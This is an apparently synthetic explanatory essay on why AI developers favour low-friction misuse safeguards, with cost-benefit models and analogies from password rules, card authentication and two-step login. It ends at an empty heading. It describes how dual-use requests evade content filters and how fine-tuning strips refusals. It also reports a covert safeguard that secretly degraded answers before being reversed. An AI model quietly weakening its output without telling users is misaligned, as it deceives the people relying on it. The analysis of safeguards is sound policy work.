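# Why AI developers favour safeguards that add no user friction, and what that leaves uncovered

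## Two kinds of safeguard and what each asks of users

Companies that build large AI models use safeguards to try to stop people from using the models for harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Most customers will never notice some of these safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the text a model learns from or training the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards require honest customers to do something, wait or go without. For example, a developer can check customers' identity papers, admit only approved organisations to its strongest model, or cap how much anyone may use it.

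Friction means any effort, delay, disclosure or refusal that a safeguard imposes on a legitimate user. A frictionless safeguard imposes none of these on most legitimate users. An access restriction limits who may use a model or how much they may use it.

### One request and the places to stop it

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced freer use of the company's models for security workers who pass a check. It gives the example request "Find vulnerabilities in my code." A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. A programmer might type this request before repairing her own software, but so might someone who has copied another company's code and is looking for a way in. Such requests are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, so their content alone does not reveal the user's intent.

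Data filtering is the developer's earliest safeguard, applied months before anyone uses the model. The developer removes selected material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's survey of methods, describes tools ranging from keyword lists to models that recognise subtler patterns. The survey concerns biology, where a developer can at least identify the documents it wants to remove, such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. But it warns that vaccine research draws on much of the same knowledge, and that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless texts. Software flaws seem even less suited to filtering. A model that had never read about vulnerabilities would probably be bad at avoiding them, and few developers want to sell a coding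 assistant like that, so data filtering does not stop a request about software flaws.

The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, either by giving it examples of refusals to imitate or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI trains its coding models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. A request to find flaws in "my code" is not clearly malicious, so the model will probably help.

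A classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests or answers, may still block those it judges dangerous. In 2026, what happened to the request at this point depended on the month. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered cybersecurity broadly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), flagged requests went to the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Security professionals soon complained. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post.

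By September the company had loosened the rule. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version let users look for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still diverted requests to write an exploit (a working attack that uses a flaw) or carry out penetration testing (a trial attack on a system to find its weak points). The programmer could now get her list of flaws, but if she asked for a demonstration that one of them was real, a different model might well answer.

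The checks described so far examine text. A developer that runs the model itself also knows which account sent the text and can watch that account over weeks. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guide for programmers who build on its models, states that for its specialised security models, OpenAI may cut off access temporarily once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the activity comes through another company's product and that company has not given each user a separate identifier, the whole company can lose access. Where identifiers exist, OpenAI can suspend the one user after warnings and a human review. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on Fable-level models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. By September it had exempted eligible business customers, who could use Fable without Anthropic retaining their data.

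A user whose request keeps failing can ask for permission. An identity check establishes who the user is. Gated access, which companies also call trusted or managed access, goes further and limits a model or capability to users the developer has approved. Banks combine the two with ongoing monitoring of customers' activity, a practice known as know-your-customer, or KYC.

Applying for access takes considerable effort. For individual access to its security programme, OpenAI requires a paid plan, stricter account settings, a physical security key and then an identity check, and it does not offer the programme in some regions. It may also ask what defensive work the applicant has in mind, and approval is not automatic. Anthropic asks for identity details, a description of the applicant's security work and a formal statement about the security controls in place. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber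 Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels of access its programme has had since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the level called Defense. Even after approval, OpenAI warns users that it may still block, slow or reroute some requests.

The last safeguard is the usage limit, or rate limit, which caps how much one account can request in a given period. The programmer checking her own software may never reach it. Someone scanning thousands of other people's programs would, but so would a busy security firm. Limits often have little to do with misuse. Anthropic, for example, cited computing capacity when it rationed Fable 5 among its subscribers in June.

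The table compares these safeguards for a model that the developer runs on its own computers.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | What a legitimate user notices | Who pays | Record of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Knowledge | Usually nothing; weaker answers on the removed subject | The developer, for the filtering and any lost ability; specialists who needed the knowledge | None |
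| Refusal training | Content | Nothing, until the model declines | The developer, for the training; the user whose legitimate request fails | None of its own |
| Classifier | Content | A slight delay; sometimes a block or a switch to a weaker model | The developer, for running a second model; the user it wrongly blocks | A flag on the request, if the developer stores it |
| Account monitoring | Person and volume | Nothing, until a warning or a suspension | The developer, for reviewers; all customers, in privacy | Stored requests and answers under the account's name |
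| Identity check | Person | A demand for documents, perhaps for a security key | The user, in time and privacy; the developer, in customers who give up | A verified identity |
| Approval list | Person | A form, a wait, possibly a rejection | Applicants; the developer, for reviewing them and in lost sales | Identity, employer and stated purpose |
| Usage limit | Volume | Nothing below the cap; a stop or a wait above it | Heavy users; the developer, in lost sales | A running count of use |

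### Served models and downloaded models

Most of the safeguards in the table depend on the request reaching the developer, as it does with a served model. The user sends a request over the internet, and the developer runs the model on its own machines and sends back an answer. The model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay on those machines. The developer can therefore use classifiers to check the model's input and output, see which account is making requests, count them, and change any of these safeguards quickly.

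An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer never sees users' requests, so it cannot count them or suspend an account. The developer could require identification before the download, but the first person to get the file can share it. The developer could also include a classifier, but whoever runs the model can turn the classifier off. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes model-level techniques, which change the parameters, from system-level ones, which operate in the software around the model. Only model-level techniques, chiefly data filtering and refusal training, are built into the model that users download.

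These safeguards do not all hold up equally well. Further training on a modest set of examples, known as fine-tuning, can undo a model's refusals. The Forum adds that this weakness also affects served models whose developers let customers fine-tune them remotely, so the boundary is slightly less clear than it looks.

The difference makes developers' motives harder to infer. A company that publishes its model's parameters and relies on filtering and refusals may want to spare its users trouble, but it may equally have no other safeguard that would still work after users download the model. Only a developer that serves its model can choose from the full range of safeguards, so its choices are better evidence of what it prefers.

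### How much friction, and for whom

Refusals and classifiers count as frictionless only because they seldom affect users, and how often they do depends on who is asking. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's new classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could mean that every user ran into them in about one session in twenty, or that one user in twenty ran into them every time. Palmiotti's complaint suggests that the experience of people who work in security was closer to the second case. Biologists are unlikely to have fared better, since Fable 5 at first diverted most questions about biology and chemistry too. The overall average hides this because most sessions had nothing to do with security, biology or chemistry.

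How much a block disrupts users also depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged user gets an answer from the weaker model and a notice naming it. Software that calls the model directly gets, by default, an error with a reason instead of an answer, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model. An error that stops a programmer's tool halfway through a job is more disruptive than a slightly worse reply in a chat window.

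This friction, which includes false positives (legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks), has been falling. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1's changes would cut security interventions in its coding tool by around 60% per session. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before. Both figures are relative, though, and between the two releases Anthropic still said its generally available models blocked "most cyber work".

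Identity checks have a reputation for adding friction, which in their present form they only partly deserve. Under their security programmes, OpenAI and Anthropic ask for identity documents only from people who want fewer refusals on security work, so other users are unaffected. Even security researchers may benefit overall, because an afternoon of filling in forms spares them interruptions for months afterwards. OpenAI presented its programme as a way to reduce friction for defenders. The checks disadvantage people who cannot or will not complete them, such as a researcher in an unsupported region or a volunteer who refuses to hand over a passport.

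The two kinds of safeguard also depend on each other. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, its automated checks moved some users to a different model, and those users had to verify their identity to regain access. The classifier in effect determined who faced the identity check.

### Frictionless is not the same as hidden

*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a notice saying that the company was still planning to add messages telling users when it had rerouted them to another model. Until those messages arrived, a user could be working with a different model without knowing it.

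A hidden safeguard is one whose action the developer conceals from the user it affects. Whether a safeguard is hidden is separate from whether it adds friction. Data filtering adds no friction for most people, and a developer can announce it openly. A classifier that never fires on a given customer adds no friction for that customer and conceals nothing from them. Concealment matters when a safeguard does act on someone, because it can leave a legitimate user worse off than an open refusal would.

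The clearest case is Fable 5, which launched with visible classifiers and a separate safeguard against requests to help build frontier AI systems, such as work on the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic originally wrote that it had put in place "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for such requests. It has since replaced that wording, but Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, preserved it. Users would get a deliberately weakened answer without being told. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

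This safeguard affected fewer people than most others on the model, but it caused an uproar within hours, some of it from safety researchers who usually side with the company. Critics presumably objected because someone who is refused can rephrase, appeal or go to a competitor, while someone who unknowingly gets a deliberately worsened answer may build on it for a week. Since nobody could tell whether this had happened to them, the doubt spread well beyond the 0.03%.

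There is still a case for concealment. The Frontier Model Forum lists it as an experimental technique, "tar pitting", for people who persistently seek bioweapon information, and says an outright refusal may prompt an attacker to vary the approach and make the misuse harder to detect. Mistaking a legitimate user for an attacker is the usual risk with dual-use requests, and the Forum concedes that degraded answers could then severely mislead that user.

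Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the safeguard visible. It now sends flagged requests to an Opus model and notifies the user, as it does with flagged security requests. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

### What friction might explain

Developers now use both kinds of safeguard. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards, while organisations in security or biomedical research must apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

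The safeguards developers choose are, on their own, only weak evidence that they want to avoid friction. Anthropic and OpenAI broadly rely on filters, refusals and classifiers for the public, and save identity checks for the few users who want capabilities the public version withholds. A company worried about losing customers would do this, but a company that cared only about preventing harm might do much the same, because the withheld capabilities are also the dangerous ones.

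Misuse can get through when it is worded the same as a legitimate request. If a programmer and an intruder type the same five words, no filter, refusal or classifier that works on those words alone can distinguish between them.

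## The developer's calculation: who pays for friction and who bears the harm

Suppose a company that cares only about profit is deciding whether to add a safeguard to its model. The safeguard costs money to build and run, and it may drive some customers away. It also averts some harm, but the company gains from this only to the extent that it would have paid for the harm itself. It therefore adopts the safeguard when

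s × H > K + d × N × m

H is the expected harm that the safeguard averts in a year, which is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. The developer would bear a share s of that harm through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a damaged reputation. The safeguard costs K a year to build and run. It also causes a share d of the developer's N users to leave, and the developer loses a yearly margin of m on each of them.

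A filter or a rarely triggered refusal has a d close to zero, so the developer pays little more than K. An identity check may cost just as little to run, but even a small d adds up to a large cost across millions of users.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 10 million users, earns $200 a year from each and would bear 10% of any harm. It would lose $20 million a year in revenue for every 1% of its users who left.

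The developer first considers filtering its training data. The filter costs $5 million, loses no users and prevents $100 million of harm. The developer would have borne $10 million of that harm, twice the cost of the filter, so it goes ahead.

The developer then considers an identity check, which also costs $5 million to run but averts $300 million of harm. However, 3% of users would leave rather than show identification. Their lost margin is $60 million, so the total cost is $65 million, while the developer's share of the averted harm is only $30 million. It therefore rejects the safeguard that would have prevented three times as much harm. For the developer to adopt the check, it would have to bear about 22% of the harm instead of 10%, or lose fewer than 1.25% of its users.

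The table sets out both decisions and three changes of circumstance.

| Case | Developer's share of averted harm | Developer's cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | $10m | $5m | Yes |
| Identity check, imposed alone | $30m | $65m | No |
| Identity check, imposed by all rivals too | $30m | $15m | Yes |
| Identity check, with 80% of misuse moving elsewhere | $6m, or $60m if the developer bears all harm | $65m | No |
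| Check only on 20,000 specialists, who buy a restricted service | Any amount | $5m, against $100m of new margin | Yes |

### Harm to people who are not customers

A negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give the example of cars with faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harm. In the worked example, the externality is the $270 million of harm that the check would prevent and that the developer would not have paid for.

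Faulty brakes endanger the car's buyer as well as other people, so the buyer has a reason to complain. When someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the customer is the intruder, who has no reason to complain about weak safeguards. The hospital may never learn which model the intruder used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A company also bears only a small share of the very largest harms because it cannot pay out more than it has, as Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote.

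Some evidence from computer security suggests that it matters who bears the loss. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) describes a survey of cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries surely differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that bearing more of the loss changes how well a company spends its money as well as how much it spends. Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people will happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon.

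*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows why making developers bear all the harm can make them too cautious. In the simplest version of the model, a single company decides when to release a technology that may turn out to be unsafe. If the technology is safe, the company earns a profit, set at 1, and consumers gain a further benefit C that the company does not capture. If it is unsafe, society suffers harm D and the company pays L of it. The company ignores the part of the harm it does not pay for, but it also ignores the consumers' benefit. These two errors cancel out when L = D / (1 + C). For instance, if consumers gain as much as the company earns, C is 1 and the company should pay half of the harm.

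The developer also does not count what friction costs users. Suppose that each user who leaves over the identity check loses $200 worth of benefit. This adds $60 million, bringing the true cost of the check to $125 million. A check that averted only $100 million of harm would then cost more than it saved, but a developer that bore all the harm would still adopt it, because its own cost would be only $65 million. The check in the example averts $300 million of harm, so it is worth having whether or not users' losses are counted.

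### When rivals do not follow

Most of the 300,000 users who leave would presumably go to a competitor that doesn't require the check. If every competitor required it, they would have less reason to leave. If only 0.5% of users then gave up, the lost margin would fall to $10 million and the total cost to $15 million, which is less than the check's $30 million benefit. Developers therefore face a coordination problem, because each would gain $15 million a year if all of them required the check but would lose $35 million by requiring it alone.

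An agreement between developers to run the check would be fragile. If two developers of equal size both run it and one stops, that developer regains the 50,000 users it had lost and attracts another 250,000 from its rival. Including the $5 million it no longer spends on the check, it gains $65 million a year and bears $30 million more harm, which leaves it $35 million ahead for as long as its rival keeps checking.

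How long that lasts therefore matters. If the rival noticed within three months and dropped its own check, the cheat would have gained about $9 million and would then forgo $15 million every year. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation: trust, a large shared gain, a small gain from cheating, a small loss for a company whose cooperation nobody returns, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. With identity checks, the gain from cheating is large, but trust is easier because anyone can open a rival's sign-up page and see whether it asks for a passport, though it is harder to see how carefully the rival examines it.

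Most recent formal work concerns the speed of AI development, not friction for users, but the problem is similar because a company that slows down also risks losing business to one that does not. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In their model, when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit, a company keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), finds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

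Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three competing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule on its own, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan took several inputs from another group's scenario and assumed others, so the exact numbers of months mean little. But the gap arises because each lab bears only part of the danger it adds and keeps the whole benefit of getting ahead, and the same reasoning applies to safeguards.

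The number of competitors may matter too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that a more decentralised market may also make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

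But competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. An agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice pays for the mistake, and competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may still spend too little, because the agencies' fees do not repay it for the full benefit of its safety spending.

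Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that safety spending never makes the model less useful, so d is zero in the formula above. The result therefore fits safeguards such as better training, which customers may value or never notice. It gives little reason to expect competition to produce identity checks, which annoy the customer and mostly protect other people.

### When misuse moves elsewhere

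An identity check also drives away some of the people it is meant to stop, who may then use something else, an effect called displacement. If 80% of the misuse moves to another provider or to an open-weight model, the check averts only $60 million of harm instead of $300 million. That is less than the check's $65 million cost, so it isn't worthwhile even for a developer that bears all of the harm. An entirely public-spirited developer could therefore reasonably decline to act alone.

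A more selfish developer might be more willing to add the check. If it worries mainly about lawsuits and headlines, it gains almost as much when an attacker moves to a rival as when the attacker gives up, because either way its own model stays out of the news. It would therefore still count the full $30 million as a benefit. That is less than the check costs in this example, but a slightly less annoying check would cost less than $30 million, and the developer would then pay for a safeguard that mostly moved the harm elsewhere.

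If every developer adopted the check, each would lose fewer users than if it acted alone. Each would also prevent more harm, because attackers would have fewer alternatives to switch to. The check would not cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### When customers pay to be checked

Now suppose the developer asks only 20,000 specialists, and no ordinary users, to prove who they are. In exchange, it sells the specialists a restricted service at a yearly margin of $5,000 each. This brings in $100 million, while the check costs $5 million to run. The check is profitable even if it averts no harm, and 1,000 buyers would cover its cost. This assumes that the money is new. If the specialists were already paying $4,000 a year for the ordinary service, the developer gains only the extra $1,000 from each.

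An access restriction that earns a developer money is weak evidence that the developer is willing to give up revenue for safety. Anderson noticed long ago that many technical protections in software really served to maintain price differences. The cheap version was often the same program as the expensive one with some features turned off. A restricted AI service can still be both a price tier and a safeguard.

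### Lost sign-ups show up at once

So far we have assumed that the developer knows every number in the formula. In practice, it can measure d by showing the identity check to a random sample of new users and counting how many finish signing up. With enough traffic, it may have an answer within days. It can't run a similar experiment for H, because there is no record of harm that never happened.

Rare disasters make this worse. Suppose the $300 million comes entirely from a 1% chance each year of a $30 billion disaster, and the check removes that chance. In 99 years out of 100, there would have been no disaster anyway, so the accounts would show $65 million lost to the check and nothing gained.

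Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. In the main version of their model, the worker has limited attention, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. They cite opponents of paying teachers by their students' test scores, who feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage.

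A product manager at an AI company could easily be in the teacher's position. If her bonus depends on sign-ups and nobody can count the attacks she prevented, she will resist an identity check even when it is worthwhile by the company's own calculation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI companies, describes managers' incentives as likely to favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. The company would then behave as if its s were lower than it is.

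Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests a remedy: put the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another. A developer could let a safety team on fixed pay decide which checks to impose. But somebody still has to settle disputes between that team and the sales team, and only the sales team will have measurements to support its case. Anderson and Moore, in a survey of security economics, argue more generally that people cannot manage risks better until they can measure them better. Higher liability alone does not solve this, because a developer that bears more of the harm still has to guess how much of it a check would prevent.

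### Other reasons to prefer frictionless safeguards

Real companies do not care only about profit. Askell and colleagues call the assumption that they do "clearly an abstraction", use it as a worst case, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. In the formula, employees who care about strangers raise s above the level set by the law and the market. Those employees may also object to identity checks for reasons unrelated to revenue.

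A developer might object to identity checks on privacy grounds, because they let it connect a person's name to everything that person has asked the model, and a thief or a government might obtain both. A developer that wants its model to reach as many people as possible might also refuse to exclude those who cannot or will not complete a check, even if they brought in no money. Both motives are plausible, but for now they are hypotheses.

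The remaining explanation is that frictionless safeguards stop more misuse per dollar. In the worked example, the filter averts $20 of harm for every dollar it costs the developer, and the identity check averts less than $5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates classifiers, which it calls content filters, as a very effective way to reduce misuse, but says that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, says developers can make safeguards in the model itself significantly resistant to manipulation. But it also favours know-your-customer checks, because they let a developer revoke a user's access. Someone caught trying to jailbreak the model would have to pass identity verification again before another attempt.

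Cost-effectiveness explains why a developer would start with the filter, but not why it would stop there. For a developer that counted all the harm, the identity check would still avert $300 million at a cost of $65 million. Even if the filter had already prevented $100 million of that harm, the remaining $200 million would justify the check. To reject it, this developer would have to believe that the check averts much less, perhaps because attackers would move elsewhere or buy verified accounts.

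### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All of these motives lead a developer to filter first, but they lead to different behaviour in other cases.

A proposed rule that every developer must check identities would be one such case. A company that mainly fears losing customers to rivals should welcome the rule, or at least mind it less than a check it adopted alone. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of a paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, makes the similar point that companies may support industry-wide regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company that objects to checks on grounds of privacy or access should dislike the universal rule even more, since it would leave users no alternative. Support for the rule would not prove that a company mainly fears losing customers,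 though, because a large company may also like a rule whose fixed costs its smaller rivals cannot afford.

How a developer treats free users is another test of its motives. These users bring in little or no margin, so a developer that is protecting its revenue should be fairly willing to check them, even if some leave, while one that cares about broad access should be most reluctant to check them. The test is weaker if the developer expects many free users to start paying.

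Privacy is easier to isolate as a motive. Suppose a developer could use a check that confirmed a user's eligibility without revealing their identity, but that took just as long to complete. The privacy objection would largely disappear, but most of the impatient users would still leave. A developer that had objected only on privacy grounds should adopt this check. Anthropic's decision to exempt eligible business customers from its 30-day storage of conversations is more ambiguous, because businesses are valuable customers who might have left and also have secrets to protect.

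Changes in liability would help too. If a new law raised the share of harm that developers bear, a developer that had been ignoring harm to strangers would probably add safeguards it had rejected. A developer that already counted all the harm would have no reason to change, and neither would one that thought the safeguards did not work.

The most direct evidence would be a company's records of an identity check it tried and then dropped. If misuse fell sharply but the company dropped the check because sign-ups also fell, that would support the commercial explanation. If sign-ups held steady and misuse did not fall, the company probably dropped the check because it did not work.

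## How websites, banks and retailers have traded security against lost customers

Websites, shops and banks have weighed security against lost customers for decades. Few companies publish records of security checks they tried and then dropped, but outsiders can see many of these businesses' choices and some of the results.

### Password rules at 75 websites

Anyone who tries to open an account on a site can see how much trouble its password rule causes. In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (2010), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley compared the rules at 75 American websites, including the most visited sites, banks, universities and government agencies. They opened accounts where they could and otherwise relied on published rules.

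They scored each rule by the weakest kind of password it allowed. If a rule demands at least N characters from a set of C possible characters, its strength in bits is

N × log2(C)

A site that accepts a six-digit password scores 6 × log2(10), or 19.9 bits. A site that requires eight characters, including uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits, scores 8 × log2(62), or 47.6 bits. If users chose passwords at random, each extra bit would double the number an attacker had to try. But "Pa$$w0rd" meets a 52-bit rule and is probably much easier to guess than "hwlbzu", which meets only a 28-bit one. So the score is a crude measure of protection, but a reasonable measure of the burden on users.

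The median required password strength was 19.9 bits for .com sites, 31.0 for banks and brokerages, 43.7 for .edu sites (universities) and 47.6 for .gov sites (government). Amazon required about 20 bits and USAJobs, the US government's recruitment site, about 52, a difference equivalent to over a billion times as many possible passwords.

The largest, richest and most attacked sites did not have the strictest password rules. Facebook, with 400 million users, accepted six-digit passwords, while Ohio State University, with about 52,000 students, required a password strength of 41.4 bits. Fidelity, which managed $1.4 trillion, also accepted six digits. PayPal required only 26.6 bits, although criminals imitated its login page more than that of any other site on the list. Rules did not seem to depend on who paid for a break-in either. American banks must refund most unauthorised transfers, but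 their rules were laxer than those of universities.

Password rules were laxer where a site depended on attracting visitors. Sites with advertising required a median password strength of 19.9 bits, compared with 41.4 bits for sites without it. The gap was almost the same between sites whose users could easily go elsewhere and sites whose users could not. Facebook earns money when people log in, so it can lose revenue when someone forgets a password. A university faces less of this pressure because its students cannot switch to a rival site to register for their courses. The University of Phoenix, which was largely online and had to compete for students, required 36.2 bits, less than most of the large universities in the sample.

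Florêncio and Herley concluded that much of the extra strictness in other sites' password rules was unnecessary. They thought it implausible that Amazon, PayPal and Fidelity would keep rules that left accounts open to guessing, so the lax rules were probably good enough. If a site locks an account for 24 hours after three wrong guesses, even a six-digit PIN can withstand a century of attempts. Stronger passwords mainly help if a thief steals the site's file of scrambled passwords and can guess without limit. A site can reduce that risk by protecting the file or by making every user memorise a harder password. Amazon's low-friction policy was therefore not negligent in itself, because safeguards that most users never noticed provided much of the protection.

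The study shows a correlation in a small sample. Most of the sites whose users had no choice belonged to universities or government agencies, and Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that these may have copied one another or followed the same federal guidelines. Banks don't fully fit the explanation either, because their rules were only moderately strict even though most of their online users were already customers and had no other website to use.

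*A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild* (Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer, 2017) checked 70 of the same sites in 2016 and added 67 German ones. The table gives the median strength in bits.

| Sample | Users can go elsewhere | Users cannot | Site carries ads | Site carries none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2010 | 19.9 | 41.5 | 19.9 | 41.4 |
| US, 2016 | 26.6 | 47.6 | 19.9 | 47.6 |
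| Germany, 2016 | 26.2 | 31.0 | 26.6 | 26.6 |

Sites whose users were free to leave had laxer password rules in all three samples. Advertising made no difference in the German sample. Between 2010 and 2016, 37 of the American sites tightened their rules and 8 loosened them. Sites that had suffered a password leak were not significantly more likely to tighten their rules, so experience of attacks does not seem to explain the change.

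German banks had the laxest password rules of all, with a median of 16.6 bits. But customers, who could check their balance with little trouble, needed a one-time code to move money, so the extra friction was limited to transfers. One bank told Mayer and colleagues that strict lockouts and secure data centres made strong passwords unnecessary.

### An extra step at the online checkout

When someone pays by card online, the shop can ask the buyer's bank to confirm that the buyer is the cardholder. The usual system is 3-D Secure, which originally required a password at the last stage of the checkout. This step reduced fraud, but the shop might lose the buyer just before the sale.

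FF News' *A fifth of payments going to 3D Secure are lost* reports that 22% of payments sent to 3D Secure were lost, based on an industry analysis from before the EU made such checks compulsory. Some of those payments may have come from thieves who gave up, and others may have failed for technical reasons, so the share lost because honest buyers left was probably lower.

Even a much smaller loss of sales could outweigh the savings from preventing fraud. In 2020, fraud made up 0.174% of the value of remote payments on French cards, according to the *Annual Report 2020* (2021) of France's Observatory for the Security of Payment Means. If a shop makes 20 cents of profit on each euro of sales and the extra step drives away 1% of its sales, it loses profit worth 0.2% of its turnover. At the 2020 fraud rate, the step would save the shop at most 0.174% of turnover, and only if it stopped all the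 fraud and the shop would otherwise have borne the full loss.

French shops could once choose whether to use 3-D Secure and did not have to justify skipping it. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported that only 19.4% of online card payments in France went through it, compared with 28% in Germany, 52.5% in Britain and 81.8% in Belgium. More and more shops were using it selectively to protect their sales.

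The EU then removed the choice by requiring strong customer authentication, which means two proofs of different kinds, chosen from something the buyer knows, something the buyer has, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. For example, a buyer might enter a secret code in the bank's app on her own phone. Her approval covers only that payment's amount and recipient, so a thief cannot reuse it for another purchase. Shops may request an exemption for some payments, such as those that are up to €30 or look low-risk, but the buyer's bank can refuse.

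Companies were slow to adopt the extra step even though the law required it. The detailed standards were due to apply from September 2019, but regulators gave companies until the end of 2020, and France allowed three more months because of the pandemic. Banks were also preparing to reject non-compliant payments, first large ones, then smaller ones. A rejected payment is worse for a shop than an extra step that only some buyers abandon. By June 2021, about 95% of French online merchants' payment flows complied, including payments with a valid exemption from the extra step.

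The rule also changed who pays for fraud when a company skips authentication. A payment provider that uses an exemption is liable for any unauthorised payment, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and ECB, the EU's banking regulator and central bank. Providers with low fraud rates may skip authentication for low-risk remote payments of up to €500, but they rarely do so for bank transfers. The EBA and ECB suggest that they may be putting security ahead of convenience. One would expect this when the company that decides whether to add friction also pays for the fraud, although providers may have had other reasons for caution.

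In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. When the recipient was outside the area, where the rule may not apply, the rate was about 17 times that of domestic payments. But nobody assigned the checks at random, and foreign payments may be riskier for other reasons. Bank transfers with strong authentication have more fraud than those without it, probably because providers apply it to the riskier ones.

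Much of the friction was also avoidable. In 2024, only 40% of electronic card payments used strong authentication, though these made up 64% of the total value. Many of the rest were contactless payments in shops.

Some fraudsters changed their methods. The EBA (2025) warned that they often target payments exempt from authentication or trick the account holder into approving a payment. Tricking the account holder accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Authentication does little to prevent this, because the account holder approves the payment. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud, compared with 38% for cards.

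### Two-step login by default

Two-step login asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a tap on the user's phone. Fortune (2021) reported that Google had for several years encouraged its users to switch it on. In *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*, Google announced that it would enrol another 150 million users automatically by the end of 2021 and require 2 million YouTube creators to use it. Evidently, a very large number of people had not switched it on despite years of encouragement.

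*Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022), Google's account of the project, reports that by February 2022 the company had enrolled more than 150 million users in two-step verification and seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among those users. SC Magazine interpreted this to mean that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. If that is the comparison, some of the difference could come from the kind of account Google enrolled first. A large effect is still plausible, because a second proof of identity should stop many thieves who have only a password.

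Kim wrote that Google was happy with how users had responded, but gave no figure for people who left or got locked out. It is reasonable to expect that few left, because the second step could be a single tap and leaving Google may mean giving up an email address that other accounts depend on. YouTube creators who refused it would have lost access to their channels. A company whose customers can leave more easily would take a bigger risk by changing the default.

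### When American states required age checks

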